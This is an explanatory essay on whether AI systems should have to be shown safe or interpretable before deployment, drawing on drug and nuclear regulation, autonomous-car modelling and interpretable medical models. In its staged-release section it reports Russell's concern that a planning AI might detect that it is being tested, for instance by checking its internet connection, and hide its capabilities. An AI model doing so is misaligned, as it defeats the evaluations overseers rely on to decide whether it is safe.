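# Safety and interpretability as conditions for deploying AI: the arguments, and what deployed systems meet

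## What does it mean to make safety or interpretability a condition of deployment?

A condition of deployment is a property that a system must be shown to have before anyone may use it. It differs from a feature, which improves a product but isn't required for its sale. Artificial intelligence (AI) now drives cars, reads medical scans, helps decide benefit claims and works as a general assistant. Researchers, engineers and regulators disagree about whether safety and interpretability (roughly, people's ability to know how a system reaches its outputs) should be conditions for deploying it.

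In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in controlled studies that the drug is safe and that it works. But a company can release a phone app right away and patch the faults after users find them.

The drug rule developed over more than fifty years. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) starts with the 1906 law, under which makers submitted nothing before sale and the government had to prove a label false before it could remove a product. In 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed 107 people, Congress required makers to show safety before sale. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness and explicit FDA approval. The default had changed from allowing the sale of untested drugs to forbidding it. The drug rule still partly resembles the app's.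 Trials cannot predict every effect, so the FDA continues to collect reports of harm after approval. Since 1992 it has also formally allowed some drugs for serious diseases onto the market on an encouraging early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, provided the maker later confirms the benefit.

The idea of an "FDA for AI" is several years old. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that examined it, thought in July 2024 that premarket enforcement of any kind was a distant prospect. It briefly looked closer in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that officials were studying a process for releasing new models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order issued on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence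 Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme instead. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and technology executives had opposed it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

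A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the AI assistant Claude, circulated in Congress in October 2026 mixes the two patterns. According to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), developers would have to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. But the government could block a release only with a judge's approval, and only if the model imminently threatened to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof on the most important decision, whether to block a release, as it did under the 1906 drug law.

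A third pattern follows the licensing of doctors, who qualify without being tested on every patient they will ever meet. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. DHInsights, a health-technology outlet, likens the paper's approach to a clinician's career, with an equivalent of the board exam, supervised piloting, periodic re-evaluation and a defined scope of practice. Engineers have a similar concept to scope of practice, the operating domain, which covers the roads, weather, patients or tasks for which a system is approved or designed.

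### Safety, interpretability and alignment

Safety means an acceptably low risk of harm in a stated use and setting, so someone has to decide what risk is acceptable and someone has to state the use. Stating the use is hard for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, because people can put it to many uses its developer never specified. Because safety depends on the use, the provider, which builds and supplies a system, shares responsibility with the deployer, which uses it on others. A hospital, for example, can make a sound product dangerous by using it on the wrong patients. A doctor's check of the output may also protect patients less than the hospital expects, because people tend to accept a machine's answer when they should question it, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

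Interpretability is the degree to which people can know how a system reaches its outputs. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, collects several definitions, including Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". A later survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still finds no consensus on technical definitions and uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

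The difference between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation matters for regulation, but loose vocabulary hides it. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough that a person can read its actual workings. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after an opaque model has given its output. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), objects to post-hoc explanation because it adds a second model to explain the first, whereas an interpretable model supplies an explanation faithful to what it computes. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and only one of them matches the process that produced the decision. The person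 who receives an explanation may have no way to tell whether it is that one.

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model. For example, a model whose structure follows medical knowledge may be clear to a cardiologist but not to a patient. They also find the boundary between ante-hoc interpretability and post-hoc explanation vague, since even a transparent model may need further processing before it gives a useful explanation.

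An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Sheh and Monteath use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system has no ulterior motive and has not been compromised by outsiders. They list it with competence and honesty as grounds for trust.

A system can have any of these properties without the others:

- Safety alone: a studio trains a neural network to win a boat-racing video game, and the network learns to circle one bend collecting bonus points. Nobody can read it and it does not do what the studio wanted, but it harms no one.
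- Interpretability alone, in the form of an interpretable model: a hospital adopts a one-line triage rule that sends home anyone under 40 with a temperature below 38 °C. Every nurse can read the rule. It would send home a 35-year-old with a heart attack, which is dangerous and is also not what the hospital meant.
- Alignment alone: a language model reliably works toward what its user wants, and gives a wrong dose for a medicine because its training text contained the error. Nobody can trace how it arrived at the figure.
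- A post-hoc explanation alone: Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, show a heat map of the pixels that most influenced an image classifier, and it reveals that the classifier recognises a sailboat partly by the sea around it. The network stays as opaque as before, and they point out that such maps do not help a person see what might have changed the result.

So a rule that demands an explanation has not thereby demanded safety, and a safety record does not establish alignment.

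### Why learned systems raise the problem

Older automatic systems raised fewer of these difficulties because people spelled out what the systems should do. Rudner and Toner give the example of a simplified aircraft autopilot built from if-then rules: if the nose drops, lift it; if the plane banks left, roll a little right. After an incident, an engineer can see which rule the autopilot applied.

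Machine learning replaces written rules with numbers that a computer fits to data. In the simplest case the result is still readable. Rudner and Toner describe a model that predicts salary from age and schooling, which in symbols is

salary = *a* × age + *b* × years of schooling + *c*

Fitting the model means finding the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best match the examples. If *b* is 2,000, each extra year of schooling adds 2,000 to the prediction, and anyone can see that and dispute it.

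A deep neural network stacks such sums. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fitted numbers, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear step (turning negative totals into zero, say) and passes the results to the next layer. There are millions or billions of these numbers, and none corresponds to "age" or "pedestrian" the way *b* corresponds to schooling. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is slightly the wrong name, since anyone with the file can look at every number and researchers understand the arithmetic. But researchers can't connect the numbers to the concepts people care about. Sheh and Monteath similarly argue that a printout of all the weights and activations would strictly count as a true account of the decision but would be useless.

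A programmer who finds a fault in conventional software can usually trace it to a line of code and correct it. The developers of a learned system have no such line to correct, and although they can retrain the system on better examples, this may also change its behaviour in other cases.

The lack of a full specification is perhaps the deeper problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specification, which defines a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified and so depends on having a specification. Engineers can fully specify how much pressure a brake should apply for a given push on the pedal, but not what a pedestrian looks like, since pedestrians include children in costume and people half hidden behind prams. That is largely why they turn to machine learning. They train the system on labelled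 examples instead of a definition, then test it on more examples. These tests don't settle what the system will do with an image unlike any of those examples. A difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift.

Generative models add a further difficulty because their outputs vary and the models change over time. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that regulatory experts and the FDA regard them as substantially different from other medical devices for these reasons.

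### Three kinds of evidence

People who want to show that a system is fit for use can offer three kinds of evidence.

- Outcome evidence is measured results from trials or use, such as crash rates or patient outcomes.
- Process evidence is records that a system was designed, tested and managed by accepted methods.
- Evidence from understanding is grounds for trust that come from knowing how the system works inside.

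Most established regimes combine outcome evidence with process evidence. The 1962 drug amendments are famous for controlled studies, which yield outcome evidence, but Meadows notes that they also formalised good manufacturing practice, which is process evidence. Aviation relies more heavily on process. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions taken throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested. They criticise much writing on advanced AI for calling a model safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and found none. They seem right about what testing at the end leaves out. Their criticism does not show that a good process is enough on its own, and they keep tests, such as those for bird strikes, among the steps.

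Understanding, unlike the other two, directly helps predict what a system will do in untested conditions. An engineer who knows the autopilot's rules can work out what it will do in a state that no test covered, whereas applying a crash rate to new conditions requires assuming that the rate still holds.

"Understanding" has a second sense in this debate. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that the person who signs off a deployment must understand the decision, how others have framed it, the justification for safety, and the system in its surroundings. Someone could read every circuit in a model and still know nothing about the factory that will use it. Barrett and colleagues worry in particular that AI tools now help write the safety documents, which can read coherently even when no human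 understands them.

The usual way to assemble the evidence is in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in British heavy industry, largely after accidents. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. Feakins and colleagues say the nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Licence conditions set out by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still require nuclear operators to have a safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

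The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Barrell (1992), writing as head of the offshore safety regulator, explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that chemical plants on land only had to give the authorities certain information, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and have the regulator accept the demonstration. The need for acceptance made the safety case a condition of deployment. But Thompson and Taylor (2018), two safety consultants, complain in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* of cases running to 800 or 1,000 pages that hardly anyone on the installation could use.

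### Strong, graded and weak claims

Two people who both say that AI "should be interpretable" or "should be safe" may be making quite different demands.

The strong claim is that nobody should deploy a system without the required property. Barrett and colleagues apply this to understanding, asserting that without enough of it, no one can make a well-justified decision to deploy a frontier model or to hold one back. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would write a strong claim into law by requiring developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's condition is weaker than the drug law's because developers would only have to submit a model for testing, while a drug has to pass.

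The graded claim is that the proof required should grow with the stakes. Barrett and colleagues agree, and note the massive increase in rigour needed to get from everyday reliability to that of aviation. The FDA's discussion paper, as Axios describes it, considers both the type of activity a device performs and how severe the consequences would be if its output were wrong. The European Union's AI law is also graded, with heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Sheh and Monteath contrast a service robot that takes the long way round a building, where a plausible explanation will satisfy the user, with a safety investigation of a self-driving car, where people need the true reason. Anyone who accepts the graded claim still has to decide where the thresholds lie and who assigns a system to its grade.

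The weak claim is that safety or interpretability is desirable but can be traded for other benefits. Sheh and Monteath intend their categories partly as a tool for negotiating such trades, in which a buyer gives up some explainability for accuracy or efficiency.

The three forms can be combined. Barrett and colleagues demand "sufficient" understanding, and how much is sufficient depends on the stakes. The British offshore rules forbade operation without an accepted safety case, but the case only had to show that the operator had reduced risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Barrell explains this as weighing the risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it. A strong rule can therefore include a trade-off, with the burden of proof on the operator.

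The strong and weak forms also face different objections. A single opaque system with an excellent record in a dangerous job is a serious problem for the strong claim about interpretability, but it does little to undermine the weak claim, which is about how much to give up for interpretability.

People on both sides often shift from one form of the condition to another. Rudner and Toner begin by saying that systems in high-stakes settings "must be interpretable by human operators" and end by suggesting simpler models "whenever possible". The second claim is much easier to defend, and accepting it does not commit a reader to the first. Opponents make similar shifts. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, quotes two critics of the FDA, Henry Miller and David Henderson, who wrote in 2007 that a regulator unfamiliar with a technology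 tends to be fearful and to require needless tests. It adds that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 the year before. If the regime is to blame for slow approval, that is evidence against requiring drug-style trials for every AI system, but it doesn't settle whether to require them for the few systems whose mistakes could kill.

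## Why should safety be shown before deployment rather than learned from use?

The rules for drugs and phone apps differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, since only the drug rule then keeps a product off the market. People who want the drug rule for dangerous AI systems usually give some version of this argument:

1. Many of the people a system could harm never agreed to the risk and get none of the profit.
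2. Every copy of a learned system has the same faults, so one error can harm many people before anyone notices it.
3. Nobody can undo some of the harms or pay for them afterwards.
4. Once people and institutions depend on a system, they find it hard to give up.
5. So when the evidence is inconclusive, the system should stay out of use and its developer should have to supply the missing evidence.

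The conclusion follows from the four premises only if waiting does less harm than it prevents, and most opponents dispute that assumption. The premises also vary in strength from one system to another.

### The premises

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent advocate of proving safety before deployment, often appeals to consent. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that developers were releasing their systems onto "hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people". In February 2026, he warned that the big technology companies were gambling with the future of the species (Bove, 2026). A person who opens a chatbot has at least chosen to use it, while a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has not. But the pedestrian never consented to human drivers either, so although lack of consent is a reason to hold the car to some standard, it's less clear that the standard should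 be higher than the one for people.

The second premise is about scale, because a bad human driver endangers the people around one car, while a software fault is in every car that runs the software. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and in both the same flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Russell's example, which he gave to Bello (2024) in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. It trapped Windows computers in a loop of restarts and stopped flights, bank services and shop tills around the world. Neither case involved machine learning, but copies of a learned model are also identical. A developer who finds a fault can therefore also send the repair to every copy at once.

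The threat of lawsuits may not make companies careful enough to replace proof in advance, because they may not have to pay for the damage they cause, or be able to. Russell gives the example of CrowdStrike, whose contract limited its liability to refunding the price of the software. Without that clause, it still could not have paid for the losses, which he guessed at $100 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Compensation also can't undo a death, but ladders can kill people too, and shops sell them without a licence. The third premise is therefore strongest where a harm is both permanent and widespread. Russell's extreme case, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, is the "potential irreversibility" of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, because if that went wrong, there might be nobody left in a position to learn from the mistake.

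In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) illustrates the fourth premise with fossil fuels. Scientists warned of global warming more than a century ago, when engines and power stations were new, and societies could have developed wind and solar power before they came to depend on oil and coal. He admits that constraints can also come too early, and imagines a British health and safety officer forbidding fire to the people who have just discovered it, in case they set their hair alight or warm the planet. So the premise supports acting before dependence sets in, but a regulator can't use it to determine when that is. Russell still prefers early rules, because rules made after a catastrophe come out of outrage and fear and can be badly designed.

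### Russell's bridge argument

Russell also argues that engineers in other fields hardly face a choice between proving safety and learning it from use. In civil engineering, the same profession builds bridges and keeps them from falling down. Russell treats carrying a load as part of what makes something a bridge, and flying safely as part of what makes something an aircraft. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, calls talk of "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, as though an alien spaceship had landed and researchers had to tame whatever was inside. He wants researchers to build systems that are safe by construction, from parts they understand.

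He answers developers who find this too hard by imagining that aviation companies had bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. The birds grow big enough to carry passengers, but they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and the regulator tells the breeders to come back when they can show that the birds are safe. He argues that developers of large language models are in the same position. They can't make high-confidence statements about safety because of the technology they chose, and he doesn't see why the public should bear the risk of that choice.

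The story is a good reply to the complaint that proof is too difficult. The bridge argument is weaker as a point about what words mean. The aeroplanes of the 1920s were still aeroplanes, even though they killed many of the people who flew in them. Even if safety is part of the definition, that doesn't settle how much safety is enough.

The analogy also depends on having a specification. Russell points out that before people take the lift to the 63rd floor, an engineer has calculated what loads and wind speeds the building can resist. Nobody has a similar list for a general assistant. Even for driverless cars, Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) found no standard way to define safety. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that safety means different things in different fields, from safe movement in robotics to reliable inference in healthcare. *What Is AI Safety?*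 (2025) argues that defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering excludes work that reduces harm from AI by other methods.

Russell concedes that "safe" is too general and too dependent on context to define. He proposes a narrower requirement that developers prove their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These are easier to state than "safe", but they aren't all precise, since a biology student and a terrorist may ask the same question in the same words.

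A partial specification can still be useful. *Safe AI* (2022) describes a design in which a conventional program monitors the learned component and switches control to a simpler backup when necessary. Engineers can check the monitor and the switch by established methods, which takes the learned component off the safety-critical path. For example, a warehouse robot could learn its own routes while a simple circuit cuts the motor whenever anything comes within a metre. The bridge analogy holds fairly well here because engineers can specify the danger without specifying the whole task. It holds much less well for a chatbot, where the danger may lie in the meaning of a paragraph. *Safe AI* concluded that engineers had no adequate framework for the coming generation of safety-related AI systems.

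Bridge engineers also learned part of their specification from failure. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for the twisting that tore the bridge apart in 1940, four months after it opened.

### What people learn only from use

A Semafor column of August 2026 compares AI to aviation, which was dangerous in the 1920s and took decades of regulation and research to become one of the safest ways to travel. The columnist argues that safety evaluations draw on past mistakes, and that few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as truly safe.

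*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes more recent cases. Epic, which sells hospital record software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy in validation came from diagnoses doctors had already made.

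This is weaker evidence for learning from use than it first appears, because a hospital could have run the tool on incoming patients without showing doctors its warnings, then compared those warnings with what happened. The fault showed up only in realistic conditions, but those don't always require deployment. A better example for the opponents is Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which began to behave strangely in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected conversations of more than a few turns, and it is hard to test in advance for what millions of users will try.

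Russell and his opponents agree that testing before release misses problems. Russell told Bello that users find ways around a model's restrictions within seconds of release, after months of testing have missed them. He concludes that developers need mathematical guarantees instead of testing, while his opponents conclude that some learning has to happen after release. Their disagreement is about whether guarantees will be available in a reasonable time, and Russell says the systems he would prefer are still some distance from replacing today's chatbots.

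The aviation precedent is also limited because the four premises mostly did not hold in its early years. Passengers were few and had chosen to fly, a crash killed only a few people, and airlines could ground a bad design. The Semafor columnist notes that, for people who fear losing control of AI altogether, AI would be the first technology too dangerous to learn about through use.

### The cost of waiting

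Delaying deployment also leads to deaths. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, estimated how many lives the United States would lose by holding automated cars back until they were nearly perfect.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* describes a computer model of yearly road deaths. Its inputs include how fast people replace their cars, how fast automated cars improve, and whether ordinary cars also become safer. Researchers used it to compare a policy that allows sales when automated cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait for 75% or 90%, across 500 possible futures. Over the first 15 years or so, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting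 saved about as many lives at best, and at worst led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

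A much smaller calculation reproduces this result and shows where it comes from. Suppose that, without automated cars, 40,000 people would die each year for 50 years. Then in any one year

lives saved = 40,000 × share of miles that automated cars drive × how much safer they are

Under early release, the cars start 10% safer and improve steadily to 90% by year 15, while their share of miles grows by two percentage points a year until it reaches 80% in year 40. In year 10, for example, they drive 20% of the miles and are about 63% safer, so they save 40,000 × 0.20 × 0.63, or roughly 5,000 lives. Under the waiting policy, sales begin in year 20, when the cars are 90% safer, and their share of miles reaches 80% in year 50. These timings match RAND's two futures. The first row below gives the 50-year totals, and the other rows give totals under different assumptions.

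| Assumptions | Lives saved by release at 10% safer | Lives saved by waiting for 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 840,000 | 432,000 |
| Cars released early never get better than 10% safer | 96,000 | 432,000 |
| Testing alone gets cars to 90% by year 15, so sales under waiting begin then | 840,000 | 576,000 |
| The same, and buyers take up the proven cars in 10 years instead of 30 | 840,000 | 864,000 |
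| A crash in year 5 leads to a 20-year ban on the early cars, which then restart from zero at 90% safer | 303,000 | 432,000 |

The result that early release saves more lives depends on the cars improving steadily while they are on the road and on drivers taking decades to switch, so that a later start means fewer automated miles for a long time. The 10% matters very little, since the first five years of early release save about 2,800 of the 840,000 lives.

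If the cars started 10% *more* dangerous than human drivers and still reached 90% safer by year 15, early release would save 834,000 lives, almost as many as before. The same reasoning would then justify selling cars that drive worse than people, and the extra deaths would fall on whoever shared the road with them in the first year or two. Someone who finds that unacceptable already thinks that the total number of lives saved doesn't settle the matter and that the consent premise has some weight.

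Kalra raised the danger in the last row herself. She said that a backlash against a crash could bring the industry to a halt, and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She also asked how anyone would know that a car had reached a given level. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), recalls earlier research showing that it could take decades of road testing to prove a car's safety before deployment. So even the permissive policy asks for evidence before sale. It sets a lower bar than the strict one, and the developer still has to show that the car clears it. (Kalra's spouse was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report.)

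The study also starts from a large existing death toll that the new technology can reduce. Some medical uses resemble driving in this respect, but a program that ranks job applicants does not. Its developer would need a different explanation of who is harmed by delaying its release.

### Do high-stakes uses spread slowly anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI is adopted slowly in dangerous settings. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which institutions make decisions using predictions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance. Most used simple statistical models that are decades old, and none used transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots. They argue that safety is a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every condition. They predict that adoption will remain slow. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where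 legal scholars discuss recent work, takes their essay to imply that new laws against catastrophic AI harms would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets.

If they are right, a general requirement to prove safety might add little. But they also say that regulators such as the FDA often enforce the slow pace, so the pace can't be a reason to do without regulators. They want rules for new high-stakes uses as these arise, but they take seriously the worry that existing rules are too onerous. Epic's tool reached hospitals despite its faults. And with general-purpose models, patients can bypass the usual gatekeepers by asking a chatbot about a dose, even if no hospital has adopted it.

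New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* treats the same slow adoption as a loss. It proposes changing the technology until developers can guarantee its performance. It recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

### Staged release

A middle position is to release a system in stages. The developer first gives enough evidence to justify a small trial, and a regulator limits the number of users, the places or the tasks. The regulator loosens these limits as good results come in. Drug trials move this way from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients. Waymo's driverless taxis have spread city by city, and in Utah doctors check fewer of an AI system's prescriptions as its record grows.

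Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of driverless cars as a feedback loop. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

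Small stages limit the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose a triage tool wrongly sends home one seriously ill patient in every 50 people it assesses. A pilot with 500 people would produce about ten such errors, and if doctors also saw everyone, they could catch most of them. Releasing the tool immediately to five million people would produce about 100,000. Staging also weakens three of the four premises. The hospital can ask 500 people for their consent, few copies of the faulty tool are in use, and the staff still know how to work without it. If the regulator limits each stage until the developer produces evidence, the burden of proof stays with the developer. If the limits lapse on a fixed date, the regulator has to prove harm to keep them.

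Irreversible harm is the hardest case for staged deployment, because a small trial limits the damage only if a single copy can't do very much. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the fitted numbers that make it work, can't take them back if the first results are bad. Russell adds that a system that can plan might work out that it is being tested, for instance by checking whether it is really connected to the internet, and hide what it can do. Good results from a small trial would then be poor evidence about the next stage, which is partly why he thinks guarantees can only come from understanding how a system operates.

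## Does a system have to be understood to be safe?

Good test results can be misleading even when a system is far too simple to deceive its testers. In the mid-1990s, a large American research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients, because a different program had learned from similar records that pneumonia patients with asthma are *less* likely to die than others.

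### The asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain where the rule came from. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) added in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

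The rule was therefore true of the records, which described people who had received treatment. But the hospitals wanted to use the predictions to decide who would get treatment. A program that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had made the rule true.

The researchers found the rule because the program that learned it produced readable rules. They assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from its inputs. But they couldn't find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home too. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a weighted sum like the salary formula described earlier. The regression model had learned the same error about asthma, but they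 could correct it by changing one weight.

This choice sacrificed some accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of pneumonia records the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another set the network led by only about 0.02.

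Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second set, which covers 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

risk score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

Each *f* is a curve that the computer fits to the data, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. The full model also has terms for ten pairs of facts, such as age combined with cancer. A doctor can view all 56 terms as graphs.

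The error was visible in the asthma graph, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Other facts about a patient add 0.8 and asthma subtracts 0.4, so the total is −1.8, or a 14% chance. If a doctor redraws the asthma graph so that asthma adds 0.4, the total becomes −1.0, or 27%, and the other graphs don't change.

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

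| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable models lost almost no accuracy. The comparison omits the neural network, but the network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the best additive model. Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for the other set of pneumonia records, where the network had been much further ahead. Their hospital-readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so they show only the six that contribute most to a given patient's risk.

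The additive model also revealed errors that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. It predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, the old network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based program had produced no rules about either, so reading its rules was a poor way to find faults in the unreadable network.

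An ordinary accuracy test would have missed all of these errors. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so a model scored better if it predicted that asthmatic patients would live. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A clinical trial could have exposed the asthma error, but it would have put the asthmatic patients in it at risk.

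Critics of interpretability requirements draw a different lesson from the case. They argue that the model was accurate, and that the mistake was using it to predict what would happen to patients without treatment when the records covered only patients who had received normal care. On this view, hospitals should use each model only for the decision it has been validated for, whether or not anyone can read it. This seems right about the cause of the error. But someone has to notice that the records don't fit the decision, and in this case the researchers noticed because of a readable rule.

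### Rudin's case for readable models

Requiring interpretable models would have little downside if they were usually as accurate as opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they often are, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She reproduces a graph from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows explainability falling smoothly as accuracy rises, but the graph is not based on data and its axes have no units.

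Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, which in practice means tables with columns for things like age, blood pressure or number of arrests. Once analysts have prepared such a table properly, she finds little difference in performance between neural networks and much simpler methods. A plausible reason is that people have already done the hardest part by deciding what to measure. Photographs consist of pixels that mean nothing individually, so the model has to learn its own concepts.

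She had herself worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when her team interpreted the results, found mistakes in the data and reprocessed it. The most accurate models at the end were simple, so in this case interpretability had improved accuracy.

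Readable models don't have to be written by hand. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped develop, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

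On the Broward County data, this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and a longer form leaves more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker support for Rudin's thesis than it looks, because COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model. Rudin says its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that courts don't need a secret formula, but weaker evidence on whether complicated models outperform simple ones. Rudin's better evidence on that point is earlier research in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending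 about equally well.

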